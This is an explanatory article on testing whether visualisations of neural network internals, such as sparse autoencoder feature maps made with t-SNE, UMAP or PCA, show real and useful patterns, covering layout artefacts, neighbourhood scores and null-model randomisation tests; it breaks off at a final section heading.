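# Testing whether visualisations of neural network internals show real and useful patterns

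## What these tools show, and what it means for a pattern to be real or useful

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the strengths of the connections between layers, and no programmer specifies what the numbers inside the network stand for. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks reach their outputs, often turn these numbers into pictures such as maps, heatmaps, synthetic images and pages of examples. Evaluating such a picture means finding out whether a pattern in it reflects something in the network, and whether seeing it helps anyone.

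### Activations, units, features and sparse autoencoders

An activation is the number that a part of a network produces for a given input. A unit is a single neuron or channel whose activation researchers can measure. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, they have a list of activations for every token. In Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, the list passed from one layer to the next has 2,304 entries.

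Single units are hard to study because many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has units by giving each property its own direction, meaning its own mixture of units. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for a property of the input.

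To find such directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}),$$

and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from the result:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The function $f$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In one SAE for a layer of Gemma-2-2b, $x$ has 2,304 entries and $z$ has 16,384, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. The entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix, written $d_i$ below, is that feature's direction, a list of 2,304 numbers. The rebuilt vector is therefore a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of a few directions.

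Training has to balance accuracy against sparsity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic, by minimising the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term grows as the rebuilt vector gets further from the original. The second grows with the total activation of the features and drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Multiplying by the length $\|d_i\|$ prevents training from lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction, which it could otherwise do by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match.

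This objective includes neither meaning nor the language model's output. People add interpretations, such as "feature 983 stands for plants", afterwards. The reconstruction is also imperfect. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so a picture of SAE features shows an approximation of the model.

### The main displays

A feature dashboard is a page showing the inputs that most activate one feature, usually with a short label. The public website Neuronpedia hosts dashboards for the Gemma SAEs. The language model GPT-4o-mini generated their labels from the top examples.

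Heatmaps colour the parts of a single input. On text, Templeton and colleagues shade each token from white (no activation) to orange (the strongest activation). On images, the colour usually marks the pixels that mattered most to an output. A feature visualisation doesn't use a real input. The researcher starts from noise, calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the activation of a chosen unit, makes those changes, and repeats until the image activates the unit very strongly.

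Two-dimensional maps show thousands of features at once. A layout method gives each high-dimensional point a position on the map. PCA keeps the directions in which the points spread out most, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep neighbouring points close together.

What the points represent matters as much as the method. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal ideation in text, applies UMAP to the decoder directions $d_i$ and describes the result as exploratory and qualitative. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a browsing tool, instead uses a text-embedding model to convert each feature's machine-written label into 3,072 numbers and positions the features by those numbers, so two points sit close together when their labels have similar wording or meaning. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) also arranges features by their explanations.

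The choice of visualisation can determine whether the viewer sees any groups. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which studies models of gene activity in single cells, replaced a UMAP plot of the decoder directions with a graph of which features fire together. The UMAP plot showed only structureless clouds because the directions were almost at right angles to one another (the average cosine between pairs was 0.0007).

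### One map and four claims

A map might show the 16,384 features of an SAE trained on one layer of a language model, with each feature drawn as a point that UMAP places according to its decoder direction. A compact group of about sixty points sits near one edge. A viewer hovers over them, reads labels about seeds, gardens, crops and forests, and concludes that the model has a group of related concepts about plants.

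This plant map is invented, but similar maps exist. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) includes a t-SNE map of an SAE of about that size on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. In that map, the features for code and mathematics are gathered in one region, which the paper calls a lobe.

The viewer of the plant map might be claiming any of four things:

1. Existence: the group is there in the high-dimensional data and not only on the page.
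2. Origin: the group comes from what the model learned and not only from the text that went in.
3. Use: the model uses the group in computing its output.
4. Benefit: seeing the group helps someone do something better.

It is possible to be right about any one of these and wrong about the next.

A pattern on a map may not even exist in the original space, because a flat page cannot preserve all the distances among points in 2,304 dimensions. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* that UMAP can separate similar SAE features and bunch dissimilar ones. For the code lobe, there is good evidence that doesn't depend on the map. Li, Michaud and colleagues first grouped the features using only which ones fired within the same blocks of 256 tokens across 50,000 documents. They then checked these groups against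 the features' original directions in two ways. Clusters computed from the directions agreed with the groups far more than shuffled labels did (by 954 standard deviations), and a simple classifier predicted a feature's group from its direction far better than from a random direction (by 74 standard deviations). Neither calculation involves t-SNE, so the drawing method cannot have produced the result. These large figures are strong evidence against chance, but they give little information about how tight or separate the lobe is.

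Even if the plant group passes such a test, it may reflect patterns in writing more than anything about the model. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, produced groups of related words without using a language model. They split Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded only which of 10,000 common words occurred in each chunk. Then they trained a small autoencoder to compress those records through a bottleneck and reconstruct them. With a bottleneck of 200 dimensions, a UMAP of the learned word directions showed distinct clusters for verbs, proper names, sports and so on. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

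With 10,000 words and only 200 dimensions, some words' directions must overlap. Overlap does the least harm between words that tend to appear together, and it can even be useful. A chunk that contains "December" probably contains "Christmas" too, so a shared component helps rebuild both. "Seed" and "soil" would presumably behave the same way.

This doesn't prove that the groups in Gemma arise the same way, but it does show that compressing text can be expected to produce clusters of related meanings, so such a cluster is weak evidence of anything peculiar to the language model. The code lobe is open to the same doubt, since Li, Michaud and colleagues defined it by features firing together in documents, and pieces of code tend to appear in the same documents. They say they have not explained why the structure forms. Bricken and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that activations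 reflect both the data and what the model does to the data, and an SAE trained on activations mixes the two. To partly address this, they trained another SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and they could not find interpretations that made much sense for the others.

Even if training produced the plant group, the model might not use it, because a layer can contain structure that doesn't affect later layers. Showing that the model does use it requires an intervention, which means changing an internal part of the model to see whether its output changes as predicted. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature that fires mostly on Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. When they set the feature to zero, the model became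 worse at predicting Arabic characters. The SAE's training did not use the model's outputs, so this effect could not have come from the data alone.

That result concerns one feature, but the viewer of the plant map is making a claim about a group. Each of the sixty features could affect the output separately without their closeness having any effect. To support the claim about the group, a researcher would need to remove what the sixty directions have in common and show that this harms predictions about plants more than removing an equally large component chosen at random. If the predictions barely change, the network has learned the group but does not use it.

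Finally, even if the model uses the group, the map may not be useful. An engineer who wants to know why a chatbot gives bad advice about watering might find the right feature in ten minutes with the map, but in one minute by searching the labels for "watering". To show a benefit, a study must compare the map with a baseline, such as the search box or no display, and measure what people achieve with each. The user study of ConceptViz, for example, reports favourable ratings from twelve participants but no such comparison.

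The four claims do not strictly depend on one another. A map laid out from labels could help the engineer find features quickly even if the model had no plant group, though it would then be misleading as a picture of the model. Labels can also lead a search astray. Yan and colleagues give an example in which a query for "fox", matched against the text of the explanations, returned features about Fox News.

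### Why people judge, and why their confidence is not evidence

Researchers need viewers to judge whether a pattern is meaningful because formulas can recognise only some meaningful patterns. Bricken and colleagues could score the Arabic feature automatically because Arabic script occupies known ranges of character codes, but they note that they could not easily do the same for text about fantasy games. They also looked for a single number to show whether an SAE was working, but the measure of total information they tried did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. They concluded that they had no metric they trusted "more than human judgment".

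These displays exist for people to read, so an evaluation also has to establish whether people can read them correctly. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that the need for explanation comes from problems that nobody can state completely. For example, a scientist cannot fully specify what knowledge is, and a safety engineer cannot list every way a system might fail. An explanation lets a person notice what the specification left out. They also observe that much evaluation has relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it", which they consider a reasonable start but a poor basis for comparing methods.

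People can feel sure they have recognised a real pattern when they are wrong. Bricken and colleagues point out that many neurons with mixed responses look clean if you inspect only the inputs that activate them most, because the mixture shows up at lower activations. A viewer who sees only those inputs will be as sure about a mixed neuron as about a clean feature, so their confidence is not evidence of which one they are looking at.

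ConceptViz gives an example of this. Feature 983 in one Gemma layer is labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics", and its most frequent top tokens are "plant", "plants" and "planted". A user of the tool found a passage that activated the feature strongly but used "plant" to mean a factory. The feature seems to respond to the word "plant" at least as much as to the topic of plants. The user found the passage because the tool plots how strongly each text activates the feature against how well the text matches the label, so texts with strong activation and a poor match appear together in one corner. On an ordinary dashboard, the label would have looked right and seemed to confirm the viewer's own impression, even though the labelling model had only read the same kind of top examples that the viewer sees.

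On a map, the viewer can also choose the group after reading the labels. Among 16,384 points there will be many small neighbourhoods. Some will have labels that go together by luck, and the viewer will notice the one whose labels make a good story.

Human judgement can count as evidence when the procedure makes it possible for the judge to be wrong. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, one author scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples drawn evenly from the full activation range. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The score included his confidence in his explanation and checks on whether it fitted the examples and the feature's effects on the output. Because of the blinding, his hopes for the method could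 not simply determine the scores, but a single judge from the team that built the method is still limited evidence.

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the tool's help, and the researcher measures the quality of the diagnoses, ideally comparing them with diagnoses made with the help of explanations written by people. In human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input, or saying how the input would have to change to change the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and computes a stand-in for quality, such as sparsity. It costs the least, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate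 once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one. For the plant map, an application-grounded evaluation would have an engineer trace a real fault, a human-grounded one would have volunteers predict which sentences activate the sixty features, and a functionally-grounded one would compute how tightly the sixty directions cluster. The computed score is evidence about whether the cluster exists but doesn't measure whether the map helps anyone, while the engineer's success would show that the map helps even if the cluster turned out to be an accident of the layout.

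## Checking whether the layout itself made the pattern

A researcher can lay out the same 16,384 features by their directions, the wording of their labels or the inputs that activate them, and each choice will produce different groups. So an evaluator needs to know what the points represent before checking whether the layout distorted anything.

### What nearness means on different maps

ConceptViz runs UMAP on the features' embedded labels. Li and colleagues also cluster the features at three levels of detail (10, 30 and 90 clusters) and name each cluster after the five words most distinctive of its labels. Neither step uses the features' directions, and activations affect the result only through the examples that the labelling model read. Positions on the map are therefore evidence only about the labels.

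Users can read too much into where a feature sits on the map. In one of the tool's usage scenarios, a user looked for features that fired on names such as Superman and Batman. Three of the features sat in clusters named "technical", "medical" and "scientific", which the user took as a sign that they were not really about superheroes. The user opened one and found that its strongest activations did come from unrelated texts. But a superhero feature with a bad label would also have landed in the wrong cluster, and the user would have had the same reason to dismiss it. A later test was better because it didn't depend on the labels or the map. The user typed in new names and found that a neighbouring feature fired on Harry Potter but not on Hercules.

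The plant map uses decoder directions. If its layout is accurate, nearby features add similar vectors to the SAE's reconstruction. This similarity is part of the SAE's geometry and doesn't depend on how the features are labelled.

A third option is to lay out features by when they fire, as *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* did when UMAP showed no groups. For each pair of features it computes the pointwise mutual information,

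$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)},$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of about four million positions (a position is one gene in one cell) at which feature $i$ is among the 32 most active. A PMI of 3 means that two features fire together eight times as often as they would if they were independent. The pairs that pass a significance threshold become links in a graph. An algorithm divides the graph into modules, and a force-directed layout draws it by letting links pull like springs while all points push each other apart.

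On this graph, nearness suggests that two features respond to the same genes in the same cells. It doesn't suggest similar directions, because pairs within a module were only 0.075 standard deviations more alike in direction than pairs from different modules. The algorithm found the modules in the graph, so the drawing did not create them. But module membership is weak evidence about any one feature, because each layer of the larger atlas has only 6 to 12 modules, which cover at least 96% of the features. The paper concedes that sharing a module may be nearly unavoidable.

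### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

t-SNE tries to give each point the same neighbours on the page that it has in the original space. It starts by turning distances into probabilities. For a point $x_i$, every other point $x_j$ gets

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should get a noticeable share of the probability. The method adjusts the width $\sigma_i$ for each point to match it, so the width is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. The method then averages the probabilities in the two directions and divides by the number of points $n$, giving $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.

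Similarities on the page use a different curve with a heavier tail:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

Finally, t-SNE moves the points $y_i$ around the page in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The layout algorithm stops at an arrangement that no small change would improve. There are usually many such arrangements, so starting from a different one can produce a different map.

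The change of curve tightens groups. If we ignore the normalising sums and set $\sigma_i=1$, a pair with similarity 0.9 is 0.46 apart in the original space and needs to be 0.33 apart on the page. For a pair with similarity 0.01, the distance grows from 3.0 to 9.9. The ratio of the larger distance to the smaller therefore rises from about 7 to about 30. This helps to fit many dimensions into two, but it also makes gaps look wider than they are.

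Distances between groups are unreliable for a different reason. With $\sigma_i=1$, a point at distance 5 has a weight of about 4 in a million before normalising, and a point at distance 10 has about 2 in $10^{22}$. Both are practically zero, so the objective hardly distinguishes a distant group from one twice as far away. The groups' final positions depend largely on where the points start and how they push each other apart. The adjustable widths also remove differences in density, because a loose group and a dense one get similar neighbour probabilities. If the perplexity is low, each point has strong ties to only a few others, so an even cloud can break up where those ties happen to be sparse.

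UMAP builds a graph first. It links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, with weight

$$w_{j|i}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the points and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. It then merges the two directions and arranges the page so that linked points attract and other pairs repel. Because of the subtraction, the nearest neighbour always gets the full weight of 1, so even an isolated point has a strong tie to something. Another setting controls how closely points may pack on the page. ConceptViz uses 0.3 where the default is 0.1, so the compactness of a group is partly the user's choice.

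Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business for *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*. Comparing clusters was the most common use of the plots (46 papers), and researchers commonly interpreted the distances between clusters even when the method does not preserve them. Some papers ran statistical tests on the data after reducing its dimensions. Many did not report settings such as perplexity, probably because they used the defaults, but a reader can't rule out that someone picked the setting that gave the best picture. People who build visual analysis tools also misuse these methods. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* and describe such misuse as increasingly common.

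### How far t-SNE can exaggerate a cluster

Earlier theory showed that t-SNE will display round, well-separated clusters if the data contain them. But a viewer needs to know whether a cluster in the plot implies a cluster in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that viewers cannot infer from the plot how strong the original clusters are.

They measure the strength of the clustering with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the dataset's score is the average of its points' scores. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means almost none.

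The theorem applies to any dataset divided into two or more clusters of at least two points each. For any number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset whose silhouette score is $\epsilon$ times that of the first, and t-SNE has exactly the same set of possible final maps for both at every perplexity. If the clusters are two equal halves, the same map, with a perfect score of 1, can result from datasets with any score between 0 and 1.

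The proof works because adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. For example, if points within a cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart, the silhouette score in large clusters is 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104. The distances become 10.05 and 10.20, and the score falls to about 0.015, but t-SNE gives the same maps as before.

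The weaker dataset may need as many as $n-1$ dimensions for $n$ points. The theorem proves that such a dataset exists, but doesn't establish how often real data resemble it. The order of the distances also stays the same, so the grouping in the t-SNE plot is present in the weaker dataset, although the plot hides how slight it is. The match is exact only without the common first step of compressing the data with PCA, but Bergam and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments that included this step. UMAP lacks the exact property, but it drew much the same clusters for a real single-cell dataset and its weakened copy.

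A related theorem is more worrying for maps of SAE directions. When all the points are almost equally far apart, tiny changes in the distances can produce any map that t-SNE is able to produce. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most about 1%, and got strikingly different pictures. They chose the changes deliberately, so this is a worst case, but SAE decoder directions are also almost equally far apart. For directions of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. In the larger single-cell atlas, the average absolute cosine was between 0.033 and 0.040, so a typical squared distance is within about 4% of 2. Any pattern in a map of such directions has to come from those small differences. The differences may be real, as the statistics for the code lobe suggest, but the map will not show that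 they are small.

t-SNE can also hide structure. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two well-separated clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. They then added one point at the overall average. In so many dimensions the centre was closer to most points than their own cluster-mates were, so it became almost everyone's nearest neighbour, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. A PCA plot of the same data barely changed. Outliers can vanish as well. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest while PCA kept most of them apart.

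The insensitivity to added distance that exaggerates weak clusters is also one reason t-SNE works so well on noisy data. Random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Because t-SNE is insensitive to that amount, it can recover clusters that the noise has obscured.

### Smooth curves from random walks

PCA has an artefact of its own. Researchers sometimes save a network's weights at many moments during training, apply PCA to the saved copies and plot the path. The path often looks like a smooth arc, but PCA itself can produce that shape, so a turn in the arc may not mark a change of phase in training.

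In *PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out what PCA does to a path in which every step is random. For a long walk in many dimensions, the position along component $k$ at time $t$ out of $T$ approaches a multiple of $\cos(\pi k t/T)$. The first component falls steadily from one end to the other, while the second goes down and comes back. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta-1$, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola.

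For a random walk through millions of dimensions, the share of variance on principal component $k$ approaches $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. Plotting these two components gives a neat curve that "explains" 76% of the variance. In real networks, including a large image classifier, the spread of variance across components resembled that of a random walk with drift. The shape of a training plot is therefore evidence about learning only if it differs from this curve in some specific way.

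### Four checks on a suspicious group

The most direct way to check whether the sixty points on the plant map are a group in the original 2,304 dimensions is to compare them in that space. The evaluator computes the cosine between each pair of the sixty directions, and between each of them and the features outside the group, then checks how much the two sets of values overlap. The evaluator can also list each feature's fifteen nearest neighbours in the original space and count how many belong to the sixty. Some closeness is expected, because the viewer picked the group for being compact on a map built to keep neighbours together. Judging how much closeness would be surprising requires a comparison with null models.

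Rerunning UMAP or t-SNE with different random seeds and settings shows how much of a picture depends on them. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. They rotated and scaled each map to fit the first as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference, which varied greatly between datasets. On one dataset made of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two analysts using identical settings could have counted different numbers of clusters.

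Stability across runs was also poor evidence that a pattern was real. For a plain Gaussian cloud in three dimensions, which has no clusters, the median of 1,000 UMAP runs was almost identical to a single run, and it showed dense and sparse patches that were not in the underlying distribution. UMAP was reproducing random variation in that particular sample. A new seed changes the method's randomness but not the sample, so the same false patches appear each time.

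Nylund and colleagues propose disturbing the data before each run, either by adding a little noise or by leaving out some of the points, and then taking the median position of every point across the runs. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patches without much effect on standard quality scores. Larger disturbances generally improved the broad arrangement but damaged the fine detail, so a small group like the plant group could be real even if it disappears under heavy noise. An evaluator should also vary the perplexity or the number of neighbours, which changes what the method is optimised to preserve.

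**A second method** can help check the pattern, and it should preferably have different weaknesses from the first. Agreement between t-SNE and UMAP doesn't add much, because both position points using local neighbourhoods and, as the experiments above found, both can make weak clusters look as distinct as strong ones. PCA is a better cross-check in one respect, because it projects the data without stretching it. Two points can never be further apart on the plot than they were in the original space, so a gap on the plot also exists in the original data. But groups with no visible gap may still be separate, since the two dimensions shown, out of 2,304, may leave out the ones that separate them. Cashman and colleagues list using PCA to find clusters as a common mistake.

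Another option is to avoid placing points by distance. Yan and colleagues built an explorer that shows a UMAP plot beside a Ball Mapper graph. Ball Mapper chooses some features as centres and surrounds each with a ball of fixed radius in the original space, so that every feature falls inside at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. In one example, a node contained three features about music albums. Two of them were nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP plot distorted how close they were.

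In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2b, UMAP showed two large clusters where Ball Mapper showed many small ones. Yan and colleagues interpret the small clusters as specialisation that UMAP missed. The small clusters could also be partly a result of Ball Mapper's settings, because the tool keeps shrinking the balls until no node holds more than five features, and smaller balls overlap less. The Ball Mapper graph is a useful check on the UMAP map, but its settings need to be varied in the same way.

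**Compute neighbourhood scores.** The best-known is trustworthiness, which penalises false neighbours, meaning points that are close on the page but not in the original space. For $n$ points and neighbourhoods of size $k$,

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\bigl(r(i,j)-k\bigr).$$

Here $U_k(i)$ is the set of points that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ on the page but not in the original space, and $r(i,j)$ is the true rank of $j$ as a neighbour of $i$. The penalty for a false neighbour grows with its true rank. A companion score, continuity, penalises the opposite error, where true neighbours end up apart on the page.

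Take ten points with $k=2$, and suppose that the map is perfect except that one point has a false neighbour whose true rank is 7. The penalty is $7-2=5$, the factor $nk(2n-3k-1)$ is $10\times2\times13=260$, and

$$T(2)=1-\frac{2\times5}{260}\approx0.962.$$

That looks excellent, but the affected point alone scores only $1-5/13\approx0.62$, because the worst possible penalty for a single point is 13 (false neighbours of rank 8 and 9).

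Averaging hides much more on a large map. If all sixty plant features had the worst possible neighbours and the other 16,324 had perfect ones, trustworthiness would still be above 0.996. The evaluator should therefore compute the score for the group as well as the whole map. Even the group's score can't show whether the map exaggerates the clustering. Trustworthiness uses only the order of the distances, which stays the same when a constant is added to all the squared distances. A strongly clustered dataset and a copy weakened in this way therefore get the same score for the same map.

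If a group fails these checks, or an expected group never appears, it is useful to know which stage is to blame. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate the stage that models who is whose neighbour from the stage that places points on the page, and they score the first before any map exists. Their scores need labels that define the expected groups. For a point $i$ with links of weight $w_{ij}$,

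$$\text{precision}(i)=\frac{\text{total weight of links to points with the same label}}{\text{total weight of all links from }i}.$$

Recall is the share of the other points with $i$'s label that $i$ links to. Suppose a plant feature has fifteen links of equal weight, and twelve go to other plant features. Its precision is $12/15$, or 0.8. There are 59 other plant features, so its recall is $12/59$, or about 0.2. Recall is bound to be low when a group is larger than the neighbourhood. Enlarging the neighbourhood tends to raise recall and lower precision.

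If precision is high but the plant features lie scattered across the page, the placing stage scattered them. If precision is low, the neighbour graph never contained the group, and the cause may be the settings, the data or the labels. Bad labels are a serious possibility for SAE features, whose labels come from a language model. The evaluator also has to assign the labels before looking at the map. Someone who draws a line around a compact patch and then labels everything inside it "plant" will probably get high precision whether or not the group means anything.

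### Whether such maps are worth using

Biologists who study single cells have debated most openly whether the layout creates the pattern, because they rely on these maps to present cell types. In *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) measured how t-SNE and UMAP change such data and found that they severely distort both distances and neighbourhoods. They argued that the maps are about as arbitrary as a layout that forces the cells into the outline of an elephant, and that researchers should not use them to explore data.

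Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The Art of Seeing the Elephant in the Room*. They agree that the maps do not preserve distances, but argue that Chari and Pachter used inadequate measures of quality. They say the maps carry biological information, and much more of it than the elephant does, when judged by whether cells keep their neighbours and whether cells of the same type stay together.

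Both sides agree about distances, and the plant map can't reliably show how separate the plant group is or how far it lies from the code features. The defence seems to have the stronger case on neighbourhoods, at least for data with pronounced clusters, because t-SNE and UMAP are designed to preserve neighbours and it makes sense to judge them on that. It is less clear that the defence applies to SAE features. Single-cell researchers can check a map against cell types that biologists have described, while most SAE features have only a machine-written label. The features' directions may also be so nearly equidistant that very small differences determine which neighbour is nearest. It is reasonable to use a map of features to choose which neighbours to check, as long as someone then checks them in the original space.

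## Comparing the display with random data and random networks

Even if the sixty plant features really are close together in 2,304 dimensions, they could be close by chance or because of the text that went into the model. An evaluator can test these possibilities by repeating the analysis on a null model, which is a version of the data or the network without the claimed structure. Any systematic difference between the real and null results must come from something the randomisation destroyed, so the choice of null model determines what the comparison can show.

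### Choosing a null model

| Null model | What survives | What a difference from it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | All the directions, and the number of features with each label | Labels are related to directions |
| Gaussian points with matched covariance | The number of points and the overall shape of the cloud | The points clump more than the overall shape implies |
| One random rotation of all the directions | Every distance and angle between features | The features line up with something outside the set, such as single units |
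| The same network with random weights | The architecture and the input text | Training contributed to the pattern |
| An early training checkpoint | The architecture, the text and whatever the model had learned by then | Later training contributed to the pattern |

Random rotation is easy to misuse. Rotating all 16,384 directions together preserves the angles between them, so the plant group stays exactly as tight and the rotation can't test whether the group exists. It could test a different claim, such as that the plant directions line up with the weights that make the model more likely to write plant words. Rotating each direction separately destroys the angles between features and produces a set of random directions.

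A researcher can randomise an entire language model, or keep its trained embeddings (the list of numbers it looks up for each token) and randomise only the layers after them. Keeping the embeddings also keeps whatever training put into them, so a difference from this random baseline shows only what the later layers added.

### A randomisation test on the plant map

The evaluator first chooses a statistic, a number that gets larger as the claimed pattern gets stronger, and computes it on the real data and on $B$ null versions. Then

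$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null values at least as large as the real one}}{B+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the real data as one of the versions. If the real data were another draw from the null model, they would be equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ versions.

Suppose that 200 of the 16,384 features have labels that match a list of plant words written before anyone looked at the map. The statistic is the average number of plant features among each plant feature's fifteen nearest neighbours in the original space. If labels were unrelated to directions, this average would be about 0.18 (15 × 199/16,383). The real value is 0.26. The evaluator shuffles the labels 99 times, and two of the shuffles give 0.26 or more, so $p=(1+2)/(99+1)=0.03$.

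This would be fairly good evidence that plant labels are related to directions, but a poor result for the viewer. If the sixty features in the group had only one another as neighbours, they alone would raise the average to 4.5. A small p-value means that chance would rarely match the pattern, but the pattern can still be very weak, so the evaluator also has to look at the size of the difference.

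The test also assumes that nobody chose plants as the topic because the plant patch looked good. If someone did, the evaluator needs to select the best topic in each shuffle too. The evaluator could score fifty topics, each relative to its own expected value, and compare the highest score in the real data with the highest score in every shuffle.

Shuffling labels can't show that training produced the group. To test that, the evaluator would randomise Gemma's weights, train a new SAE on the resulting activations, label its features in the same way and compute the same statistic. Each randomised network needs its own SAE, which takes a lot of compute, but twenty networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05 if they all score lower than the real one.

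### A dead salmon in a language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-scanning study. Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in emotional social situations and ran a standard analysis. Activity in some spots in the salmon's brain appeared to predict the situations, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

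The 2025 paper does something similar with BERT, an older language model from Google, after randomising its weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they computed principal components and tested whether each one correlated with the review being positive. Some components passed the usual threshold of $p<0.05$, although the network had learned nothing. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment with some success.

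The paper concedes that the correlations are the easy case, since a correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. Someone who tested all 16,384 features on the plant map for a link with plant text would expect about 819 to pass at the 0.05 threshold by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.000003. A randomisation test needs more than 327,000 null versions to reach a p-value that low, which is a practical reason to compare maximum scores instead.

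The probe is a harder case because the random network's activations carry information about the words in a review. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so the test may have missed a real but modest difference.

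The paper separates four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or uncorrected multiple tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment from the activations and reports that the network computes sentiment.

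The random BERT demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch. Null models work well against many mismatches but much less well against non-identifiability, which the paper presents as the deeper problem. In its smallest example, two units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. An explanation that mentions only the first unit predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that mentions only the second. Comparison with a random network can't help choose between these explanations, but changing one unit at a time shows that both units matter.

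### Whether the lobes could be noise

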